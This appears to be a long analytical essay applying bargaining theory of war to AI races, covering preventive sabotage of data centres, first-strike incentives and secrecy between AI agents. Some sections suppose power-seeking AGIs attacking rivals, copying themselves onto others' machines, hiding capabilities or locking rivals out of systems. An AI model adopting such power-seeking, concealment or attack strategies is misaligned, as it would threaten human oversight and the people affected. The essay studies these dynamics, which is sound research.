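In the basic bargaining model, a state that knows exactly what its rival would accept always prefers to concede it, however much it is, because fighting would leave it worse off. If ignorance is the only cause of war, Britain must have fought Germany because it didn't know how much Hitler wanted and offered too little, a kind of reading Powell calls bizarre.

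British leaders were unsure at first how far Hitler meant to expand. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior Foreign Office official wrote that this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but that nobody should rush to that conclusion. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to find a point at which Hitler would be satisfied. Germany's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 then made Britain more and more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". On Powell's account, learning more about Germany made Britain more willing to fight.

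Powell concludes that Britain and Germany would have fought sooner or later even with complete information, though he admits that this is a judgement about something that never happened. He accepts that better information might have delayed the war, because Hitler might have held back if he had known that Britain would stand firm. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it within hours after hearing that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy wasn't ready to fight. He told Göring that he wanted to see whether he could "eliminate British intervention", and even on 31 August he expected Britain and France not to strike. But in the summer of 1940, when little doubt about Britain's position remained, Hitler attacked Britain because it was standing firm.

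The case is better evidence that learning can lead to war than that a shift in power caused this one. Powell lists Czechoslovakia among the prizes that strengthen whoever gets them, and a Germany that controlled the East would have been hard to hold to any agreement. But Hitler's aims may have mattered as much as his inability to make a believable promise.

### How such a war could end

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and find that 67 of them ended short of total military victory. These endings are hard to explain if B attacks because it can't trust a stronger A, since the promise that A couldn't make before the war is no easier to make during it.

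Fearon came to share this doubt. In the 2007 draft *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, he notes that long conflicts often end in negotiated deals, and that the two sides often seem to have learned something by fighting, whereas a pure commitment problem leaves nothing to learn. His alternative model combines hidden information with offers that one side can take back. In the model, a government doesn't know whether a rebel group is weak or strong. If weak rebels accepted a modest offer, they would reveal their weakness and the government would then cut the offer, so they imitate strong rebels. The government therefore has to fight to find out which kind it faces. If the rebels survive for long enough, the government makes an offer that either kind would accept.

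Leventoğlu and Slantchev instead try to defend the explanation of war that needs no hidden information. In their model, war is a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one, and the shift in power comes from the advantage of a surprise attack. Each battle destroys resources, so each side has less to gain by breaking the next truce.

Suppose each side has 12 units of resources and every battle destroys 1 unit on each side. A surprise attack has a 10 percent chance of destroying the victim, in which case the attacker takes everything that is left. If it fails, the two make peace. Attacking during a truce is worth 0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 11 = 12.1 units, slightly more than the 12 each side keeps in peace, so the truce fails. After one battle, each side has 11 units. A surprise attack is now worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, the same as peace, so the fighting can stop. Even if both sides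 work this out in advance, they can't skip the battle. With larger stocks of resources, the fighting may destroy more than the original prize was worth.

Fearon objects that this model makes strong assumptions about how wars work, including that a successful surprise brings total victory, and that it can't explain wars in which learning seems to have made a deal possible. The original result still holds, but these criticisms make it less likely that shifting power alone explains a long war with a negotiated end. A short contest in which the winner deletes the loser would fit the simple model quite well.

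### Limiting the shift

A rising side would often do better to give up some of its growth. In the data-centre example, A gets 2.4 if B attacks. If A could reliably hold its future odds to 60 percent, B would prefer to wait. Even if A gave up the whole first period's output, its later share would then be worth 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.32 today.

Fearon finds something like this in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Such transfers work because they change what each side could win by force later, so nobody has to trust a promise about how the stronger side will behave. But B must be able to see that A has given up the extra strength and can't quickly get it back. A state can hand over a province in public, but an AI developer that promises to slow down would have to show that it isn't training a more powerful system somewhere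 else.

### Preventive action between AI developers

Since 2025 this argument has become central to a debate about superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it first might gain power very quickly, because AI systems could do the research to build better ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces the worry about uneven growth back to Thucydides, and adds that states and societies might have time to adapt if superintelligence arrives slowly.

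Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of such AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could be cyberattacks on data centres or, as Delaney describes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, physical strikes on them and their power supply. In Powell's terms, sabotage prevents the shift in power and may cost far less than a full war. Proponents hope the threat alone will be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) with an argument very close to Fearon's. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

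*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) names three conditions under which a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war between great powers. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, might not know about the project, or might think they could win the race themselves. In the first two cases, peace depends on the rivals failing to foresee the shift in power. The paper argues that secrecy is probably impossible because the project would have to be so large.

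Several critics doubt that the shift would be large enough to justify an attack. One is Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. To overcome this protection, an AI-equipped attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chances. The rival could also add decoys, hide weapons at sea or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would barely improve the odds of conquering a nuclear power, and the attempt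 could destroy most of what the two sides were fighting over.

Delaney also counts nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice a dangerous project and respond, but a sudden technical breakthrough might not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a leader might lose much of its advantage to hackers who steal its models or attack its systems, though better defences could prevent this.

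Leaders' beliefs about the technology may matter more than what it can do. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is unrealistic. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what would make a preventive attack more or less likely. According to RAND's summary of their study, uncertainty about AI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make them better prepared but may also give them a reason to attack.

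In a variation on the data-centre example, uncertainty can prevent war. Suppose neither side knows whether A's odds will jump to 70 percent or stay at 30 percent. If B can expect good terms in either case, it will wait unless it thinks the chance of a jump is above about 78 percent. B would go to war if a perfect forecast showed that the jump was coming.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Making a large sacrifice now wouldn't prove much, because an aggressive government would make it too. Such a government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack until it is dominant. The risk to its reputation might not restrain it either, because a dominant country may not need anyone's good opinion. Even sincere leaders can be replaced, or change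 their minds once they have the power.

Patell and Guest find more promise in the United States placing assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its word, but the assets would have to be worth more than domination. They also consider AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Rivals would need to know that these systems would refuse reliably, that later systems would refuse too, and that no secret system lacked this restriction. Patell and Guest think that no measure of this kind would fully reassure a rival that was certain of both the American advantage and the intention to use it. If the rival had realistic doubts about either, a combination of weaker measures might be enough.

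Other proposals address the shift in power itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States become more resilient and prepare ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival's progress would threaten it less. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game model to study when countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

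Most of this debate is about governments, and its most reassuring argument depends on nuclear weapons, which can make an attack ruinous even for the winner. Two AI agents competing for computing power might have no comparable deterrent. One of them could also become much stronger within days by moving to better hardware or copying itself onto more machines. They might predict each other's growth far better than the governments of 1914 did, but this would help them settle only if they could also limit that growth or make promises that would still bind them afterwards. People who bargain with increasingly capable AI systems face the same problem, as the side losing relative power.

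## First strikes, indivisible prizes and the cost of staying armed

A preventive war happens because one side's odds are about to change. Two sides can also fail to keep the peace when their odds are steady, if attacking first improves the chance of winning. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight. Both would gain from an agreement to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible because each side can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate.

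### When no division is safe from a surprise attack

Suppose A wins with probability p if both sides attack at the same moment. Attacking first adds f to a side's chance of winning, so A wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if B does. A war destroys a fraction d of the prize.

A will leave B alone only if its peaceful share is at least (p + f)(1 − d), which is what it can expect from a surprise attack. B needs at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). If these two amounts add up to more than 1, no division satisfies both sides. Powell writes the condition as

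2f(1 − d) > d

For example, suppose the odds are even and a war destroys 20 percent of the prize. If attacking first adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, each side can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them 0.52. If attacking first adds only 10 points, each can expect 0.48, so any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.52 is stable. With no first-strike advantage, A's share could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

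The table gives each side's expected payoff in the 15-point case if they have divided the prize equally.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.28, B 0.52 |
| A attacks | A 0.52, B 0.28 | A 0.40, B 0.40 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 0.40 each instead of 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Predicting the outcome better wouldn't help, because both sides already know every number in the table.

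An advantage for the attacker causes this commitment problem only if it improves the attacker's odds of winning. Fearon considers two other meanings of offensive advantage. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, fewer settlements are acceptable, but the commitment problem doesn't arise. If a new weapon makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, sides that care mainly about survival fear war more and may be keener to settle.

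Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of striking first, but they don't seem to have thought that one side would attack regardless of how diplomacy turned out. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. They began to worry about who would strike first only late in the crisis, and even then they saw large political disadvantages in striking first.

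He thinks it more plausible that these advantages make other causes of war worse. In the 10-point example, the range of stable settlements is only a fifth as wide as it would otherwise be, so a fairly small misjudgement about what the other side will accept can lead to war.

Some scholars describe a milder problem, in which neither side wants to attack but each would if it expected the other to. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this by talking. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that mutual fear of a surprise attack might still build up until one side struck, but Powell has argued that this wouldn't happen between rational adversaries.

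### Whether AI systems would strike first

Fearon's historical argument may not apply to AI agents, who could face new weapons that they have no record of living with peacefully. An attack on software might also do little damage. If it destroys only 5 percent of the prize, a first-strike advantage of just over 2.6 percentage points is enough to make every division unstable, compared with 12.5 points if it destroys 20 percent.

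Surprise probably matters a lot in such attacks, because a defender can repair a flaw once it knows about it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is a 99 percent chance that the defender has repaired a different flaw from the one the attacker found. The defender is likely to be safe only after it has found most or all of the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect attackers to have the advantage when both sides invest little, and think defenders may have it when both invest a lot.

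The ability to copy software could make a first strike more or less attractive. An AI that could copy itself onto a rival's machines would capture most of them undamaged. But a rival with hidden copies elsewhere could survive the attack and retaliate, as a country with nuclear missiles on submarines can. Hidden copies would also solve the gunslingers' problem with punishment, since a victim could return to punish its attacker.

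Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first AGI will attack every potential rival as soon as it can. By an AGI they mean an AI that plans strategically and seeks power. In their simplest model, the attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. If the rival is about 60 days behind, and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence about 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the leader has about a 0.3 percent chance.

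In later versions the AIs choose whether to attack, and the leader almost always does unless a failed attack would bring a substantial penalty. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to build defences instead, because a rival might attack it first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs less certain about their rivals' capabilities. Their suggestion is the opposite of what bargaining theory usually recommends because the AIs in their model can't make deals.

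They defend leaving deals out by arguing that a leader would still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions. That isn't always true. Suppose the leader is certain to win, but an attack would destroy 20 percent of the resources. The leader would end up with 80 percent by attacking, so it would lose by attacking a rival whose concessions had already left it with 85 percent. The leader has a better reason to attack if the rival will soon complete a defence and can then refuse further demands, but that is the problem of preventive war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a leader might keep an agreement if it had much to gain from trade. Their model can help work out when a surprise attack would succeed, but it can't show that an AI would prefer one to a settlement.

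### Giving up a prize piece by piece

Two sides can avoid war if one hands over a source of strength to the other in small pieces, but the other may end up with all of it. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) worked out when this happens.

Suppose a data centre produces output worth 1 in every period, the discount factor is 0.9, and a war would have a one-time cost of 1 for each side. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. If A's chance of winning always equals the share it already holds, A can take another percentage point in every period (exactly c_B(1 − δ)², with c_B and δ as before), and B will let it. Starting from an even division, A owns the whole data centre after 50 periods. B can foresee this from the start, but at every step fighting would be no better for it than giving in. Schelling called taking a prize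 in thin slices "salami tactics".

B does much better if its odds depend less on what it holds. Suppose A's chance of winning is 25 percent plus half of its share, at least over the middle of the range. Each of A's demands is then smaller than the last, and its share never reaches 70 percent. At 70 percent A would have a 60 percent chance of winning, so B could expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from a war, the same as its remaining 30 percent is worth. Fearon found that almost any starting point leads to a stable division when the odds respond weakly to resources. When they respond strongly, the side that starts out weaker loses everything or nearly everything.

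A jump in the odds of winning can cause a war. Suppose A holds 30 percent of the data centre and would win a war half the time. War is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to A and its current share is worth only 3, so A will fight unless it gets a concession. But the next machine that B gives up would let A control the power supply and raise A's odds to 70 percent. After that, A could push B down to 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. If B gave up the machine, it would get at most 0.7 now and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the later periods, a total of 2.5, compared with 4 from fighting at once. B therefore fights, although a permanent division that gave A 45 percent and B 55 percent would be better for both than war.

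Fearon points out that the obstacle in cases like this is a commitment problem, though B's refusal to part with a single machine might make it look as if the two sides regard the data centre as indivisible.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to allow only two outcomes. The quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was about which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon says that probably nobody suggested the two candidates take turns, a year at a time, but he doubts that the nature of the issue ruled this out. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that the arrangement would have been politically unworkable at home.

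Disputing parties can often find a compromise even when the prize seems indivisible. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Fearon thinks that when a prize seems indivisible, something else is usually preventing a compromise, often domestic politics. European rulers once bought, sold and partitioned land fairly freely, but the rise of nationalism made this much harder, even though the land was as divisible as before.

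Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate explanation for war. Suppose A would win a war over an indivisible prize 60 percent of the time, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the prize's value. War is then worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, and both prefer it to fighting. The same argument works for agents who love risk, because the lottery is the same gamble without the damage.

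The loser of the draw could attack anyway, which is the same difficulty as before. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. Two companies can save legal fees by accepting an arbitrator's decision, but only if the loser can't ignore it and go to court. Experimenters have since compared binding and non-binding lotteries in the laboratory.

Powell's argument seems right, and it implies that negotiators facing an indivisible prize need a way to make the loser accept the result, rather than a cleverer way to divide the prize. Two AI agents might want exclusive control of the same system, for instance because each wants to give it a different goal. They could draw lots, but they would need a way to stop the loser from attacking afterwards. They could also take turns, but the one that went first might change the passwords to keep the other out.

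When A and B award a prize by a single draw, winning it can sometimes make the winner strong enough to deter the loser from attacking. Suppose they both want a system that is worth $100 and strengthens whoever controls it, and an attack costs $20. If the loser's chance of winning a war falls below 20 percent once the winner has taken control, the loser would expect to lose money by attacking. A single draw may therefore be a safer way to award a strategic prize than handing it over in pieces, which is dangerous.

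### Why agents who expect to settle still arm

The odds of winning a fight depend partly on how much each side has spent on weapons. Agents who plan to divide a prize according to those odds therefore have a reason to arm, even if they are sure they will never fight.

In a standard model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. If A spends a and B spends b, A's chance is a/(a + b). Suppose the two sides divide a prize of 100 in that proportion. A ends up with

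100a/(a + b) − a

and it gains by spending more as long as 100b/(a + b)² is greater than 1. When the two sides are equally matched, this stops being true once each has spent 25. Each then receives 50 and has 25 left after paying for its weapons. They have lost half of the prize without a fight, although both predicted the odds correctly.

If neither had armed, each would have kept 50. But if B has no weapons, A can raise its chance of winning to 100 percent by spending almost nothing. A promise to arm lightly is also hard to keep. If both spend 10, each is left with 40, but A could raise its spending to about 22 and be left with about 47.

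Agents who expect to settle may even arm more heavily than agents who expect to fight, because better odds bring them a larger share of an undamaged prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war would destroy 20 percent of it. Agents who expect to fight are competing for 80, and each spends 20 on arms and ends up with 40 − 20 = 20 on average. If they expect to divide the prize according to their odds of winning, each spends 25 on arms and ends up with 50 − 25 = 25. Settling avoids 20 in damage, but the two sides together spend 10 of that on extra weapons.

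How much the two sides spend on weapons also depends on the rule they use to divide the prize. If they give each side what it could expect from war and split the remaining 20 equally, additional weapons are worth no more than they would be in a war. Each side then spends 20 and is left with 30. Two agents who expected to be equally matched would both prefer, in advance, this rule to dividing the prize by the odds.

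### When deterrence costs more than a war

Weapons wear out, and rivals develop new ones, so two sides that remain independent may have to pay for arms for ever. The winner of a war no longer has a rival and can stop buying weapons. Powell shows that this can make war attractive even if the odds never change and neither side has a first-strike advantage. Very patient sides prefer a war when it would destroy a smaller fraction of resources than both sides together spend on deterring each other.

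Suppose two equal countries each produce 50 a year and must spend 15 on deterrence, which leaves 35. A war would permanently destroy 20 percent of their combined production and leave the winner with 80 a year. With even odds, war is worth an average of 40 a year to each side, so both prefer it to the armed peace. If deterrence cost each country only 8 a year, each would keep 42 and neither would attack. Mutual disarmament would be better for both than war or armed peace, since each would keep all 50, but a country that disarmed alone would be easy to conquer.

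President Eisenhower seems to have considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Powell quotes a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but worried about paying for it. The United States never launched such a war, so the letter is evidence only that a leader took the argument seriously.

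Others have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argued in 2000 that winning a war now can weaken a rival in every later period, so agents who care more about the future may have more reason to fight. The political scientist Andrew Coe, in the 2012 paper *Costly Peace*, treated the costs of peace as a separate explanation for war.

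Arming can also create a need for more arming. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. When a state buys arms to deter its rival, it has less left to enjoy in peace. Peace is then worth less to that state relative to war, so it becomes harder to deter and its rival has to arm more as well. The states can agree to limit their arms, but only to the point where further cuts would tempt one of them to attack. They waste resources on arms even when each knows what the other wants.

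In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends Fearon's model and argues that a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under some conditions, although one might expect weapons that favour the attacker to make all of these problems worse.

AI agents that could merge might avoid the cost of staying armed, since a single successor would have no rival to deter. If A and B merged before either had armed, they would keep the whole prize of 100 instead of spending half of it on weapons. But if the weight the successor gives to each agent's goals depends on that agent's odds of winning a fight, both still have an incentive to arm before the talks, as one LessWrong reader worried. They would have to fix the weights early, or agree to ignore any weapons built after a certain date. Each would also need to be able to detect any secret arming by the other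 during the talks, because in the contest model even a very small arsenal wins the whole prize against an unarmed rival.

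## The view that agents will hide what decides the fight

The argument that capable agents will agree on the odds of a fight and then settle assumes that they will share their private information. Critics reply that rivals, however intelligent, have good reasons to hide it. An agent may have armed in secret, found a flaw in its rival's defences, or mind losses less than its rival thinks. An agent that revealed this could lose its bargaining position or its best chance of winning.

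### When the best demand risks a war

Fearon uses a simple game to show how hidden information can make it rational to risk a war. A demands a share of a prize, and B either accepts what is left or fights. Suppose the prize is $100 and both sides know that each has a 50% chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost A $10 and B somewhere between $0 and $40. Only B knows its exact cost, and A considers every amount in that range equally likely. As shares of the prize, the costs are c_A = 0.1 for A and c_B between 0 and 0.4 for B.

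If A demands $50, B always accepts, because war can't be worth more than $50 to it. If A demands $65, accepting would leave B with $35, so B fights if war would cost it less than $15. The chance of that is 15 in 40, or 37.5 percent. A gets $65 if B accepts and can expect $40 from a war, so this demand is worth about $55.60 to A on average.

| A demands | Chance of war | A expects on average |
|---|---|---|
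| $50 | 0% | $50.00 |
| $60 | 25% | $55.00 |
| $65 | 37.5% | $55.63 |
| $70 | 50% | $55.00 |
| $80 | 75% | $50.00 |

A can't do better than asking for $65. Asking for one more dollar would gain A $1 in the 62.5 percent of cases where B accepts, an expected gain of 62.5 cents. It would also raise the chance of war by 2.5 percentage points, and a war leaves A $25 worse off than getting the $65, so the expected loss is also 62.5 cents.

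If A knew B's costs, it would demand exactly as much as B was willing to give up, and they would never fight. A would also get more, $70 on average. Yet A isn't making a mistake when it demands $65, and the two sides agree completely about the odds. Rational agents can therefore fight even when they agree about who would win, because one can be unsure how much the other minds fighting. A would avoid all risk of war only if fighting would cost it at least $40.

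The result can hold even when A is able to change its demand later. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, let the side making the offer take it back after the other accepts, and found that it has no reason to. When B accepts the $65 demand, A learns that war would cost B at least $15, and B might worry that A will then ask for more. But asking for another dollar would now add a 4 percent risk of losing $25, which cancels the gain. They found the same behaviour when A could also improve an offer that B had refused, as long as B could attack at once instead of waiting.

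### Why talk is not enough

A learns nothing by asking B how much a war would cost it, because B will give whichever answer leads A to demand the least, whatever the true figure is. The risk of war therefore stays at 37.5 percent. Fearon proved that if B's statements have no direct effect on either side's payoff, A makes the same demand whatever B says, unless A chooses among its demands at random.

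Something like this happened in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military action against it. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have realised that Germany needed a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for anyone to back down.

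A warning is informative only if a bluffer wouldn't want to give it. States can give themselves something to lose when they issue a warning by mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' reputations at home. However, the actions that bluffers avoid tend to create a real danger of war, so a side may have to risk a war to show that it is willing to fight one. Some small states have even fought wars they expected to lose, so that future opponents would hesitate.

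A mediator can't fully solve this problem either. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, prove that when each side has private information about what it would get if talks failed, a procedure that always produces a deal can't give a side better terms for having a better alternative. If it did, everyone would claim to have one. The proof assumes that both sides know a deal is always better than no deal, that every combination of alternatives is possible, and that one side's gain is the other's loss at a constant rate, as with money. In the example above, a mediator could keep the peace by always giving each side $50, but A would prefer to gamble on its $65 demand.

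If B's strength is hidden, there may be no peaceful procedure that both sides would accept. Suppose the two sides are contesting $100, and B is either strong, with a 75 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 25 percent chance. A thinks the two are equally likely, and fighting would cost each side $10. A strong B can expect $65 from war and won't accept less. Since a weak B can imitate a strong one, a procedure that never leads to war has to give either type of B at least $65. That leaves A with $35 at most, but A can expect $40 by attacking immediately. To avoid the risk of war, B has to be able to prove how strong it is.

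### When proof would destroy the advantage

Japan faced this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain Russia would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army. Russia turned down compromises over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, largely because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.

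Most historians who have studied the case think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Fearon gives two reasons why Japan couldn't just correct Russia's mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army. And if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack, making the plan less likely to work.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, developed this second reason into a model in which proof is free and completely convincing. In the usual models, strong states would always use such proof to get better terms, but in Lindsey's they may refuse, because an opponent who knows what is coming can choose the right defence.

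For example, suppose B has a secret way to attack A. It works 80 percent of the time if A is guarding against something else, but only 40 percent of the time if A is ready for it. The prize is $100 and fighting costs each side $10. If B proves that it can attack this way, A prepares for it, and war is then worth $30 to B and $50 to A. If they split the $20 saved by peace equally, B gets $40. If B keeps the secret and A guards against the wrong attack, war is worth $70 to B. So B should stay silent and fight if it thinks A is more than 25 percent likely to guard against the wrong attack, unless A offers it enough without proof.

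A weak side can have the same reason for secrecy. In 1943 the Allies planned to invade Sicily, but it was such an obvious target that they had little hope of surprise. They tricked Germany into believing that they also had a large army ready to attack Greece, and Germany moved some of its forces away from Sicily. Proof that this army didn't exist would have helped the defenders. Lindsey concludes that a war can happen because one side overestimates the other. Overestimating an opponent makes a side more willing to compromise, but it also makes that side defend the wrong places, and the second effect can be larger.

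One reader made a similar point about AIs in the LessWrong discussion, after another commenter suggested that two AIs could agree in advance to exchange information and then bargain. The reader had what they called an amateur's hunch that a secret important enough to make an agent fight rather than bargain may also be important enough to make it fight rather than join the exchange. Lindsey's model shows that this can be true when the agent that receives the information is free to use it.

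### Whether two optimistic sides can rationally fight

Japan and Russia seem to fit Blainey's account, in which wars start because both sides are optimistic. Political scientists disagree about whether this could happen between two sides that are fully rational and know it. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that it couldn't.

They give the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think she should play with a 4 or higher, since a 4 beats a random roll more often than it loses to one. But Bob will reason the same way and play only with a 4 or higher, so Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can now at best tie, and each of them will play only with a 6. They would then always tie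 and both lose the fee, so they never play.

In the same way, a country that sees its rival choose to fight should infer that the rival has good private information and become less confident. Fey and Ramsay proved that two countries can't go to war out of mutual optimism if four conditions hold:

- They have the same priors.
- They draw every inference that their information allows.
- Both know when a war is about to happen.
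- Either of them can insist on a settlement instead.

They also rule out gains from a surprise attack.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject the last of the four conditions. In their model one side makes an offer and the other can start a war by refusing it. In the example where B might be strong or weak, A can offer $65, which B will accept either way, and keep $35, or it can offer $15, which only a weak B will accept. The $15 offer leaves A with $85 half the time and a war worth $15 the other half. That averages $50, so A offers $15, and they fight if B is strong. Both sides were then optimistic, because A thought it had a 50 percent chance of winning and B knew its own chance was 75 percent. A would have offered $65 only if it had thought B was at least 71 percent likely to be strong.

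Fey and Ramsay object that A isn't optimistic when the war starts. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather pay $65 than fight. In their view, the two sides fight only because the rules of the game prevent A from reopening talks. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could have any of three levels of strength, A may still be optimistic after the first refusal and make another offer that is too low. They also show that if A could always stop a war by reopening talks, B's threat to fight would not be credible and A would never concede anything. There would be no war, but B would be left with terms it liked less than fighting.

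Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right about the kind of conflict that matters here, because one AI can attack another without the other's consent. Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies better to a contest that both sides must agree to, like a bet.

A later paper, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019), lets either side start a war alone. It finds that mutual optimism isn't always enough to cause war and is never necessary for it, and that two pessimistic sides can also fight. Suppose two agents can split $100 evenly or fight over all of it at a cost of $10 each. Two thirds of agents are sound and one third have a hidden flaw. A sound agent beats a flawed one 65 percent of the time, and two agents of the same type have even odds. Against a random opponent, a sound agent wins 55 percent of the time, so it can expect $45 from war and should prefer the $50 from peace.

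But if a sound agent expects other sound agents to attack, it expects a war with any sound opponent whatever it does, so its choice matters only if its opponent is flawed. It can expect $55 from attacking a flawed opponent, so it attacks, and so does every other sound agent. The same agents also have an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. They have the same information about the odds in both equilibria, and only their predictions about each other's choices differ.

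If private information were the main reason leaders disagree about strength, rational leaders should become less confident when an opponent refuses to back down. Fearon didn't know of a clear case of this in any international crisis, though leaders often revise their views of how willing an opponent is to fight. He suggests that many disagreements about strength may come from limited reasoning instead. If so, AIs that reasoned better could avoid some of the wars that people have fought, but they could still fight because of information that remains hidden.

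### Uncertainty that agents create

Even agents who start with no secrets may create some. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study two states that have no private information at first and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. They find that each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, although this creates a risk of war.

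A model in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) shows how this works. Suppose A and B will bargain over $100, and a war would destroy $20 of it. Each can first spend $9 to arm in secret. An armed side beats an unarmed one 80 percent of the time. If both or neither are armed, the odds are even.

If A were sure that B was unarmed, A would arm, because it could then expect $64 from war instead of $50 from an equal split. But if each were sure that the other was armed, they would settle for $50 each rather than fight, and either could have saved $9 by secretly not arming. Neither situation can last, so each side arms with probability one half. When they bargain, two unarmed sides divide the money equally, an armed side gets $64 from an unarmed one, and two armed sides fight. They therefore go to war a quarter of the time, even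 if they coordinate on the most peaceful way of bargaining.

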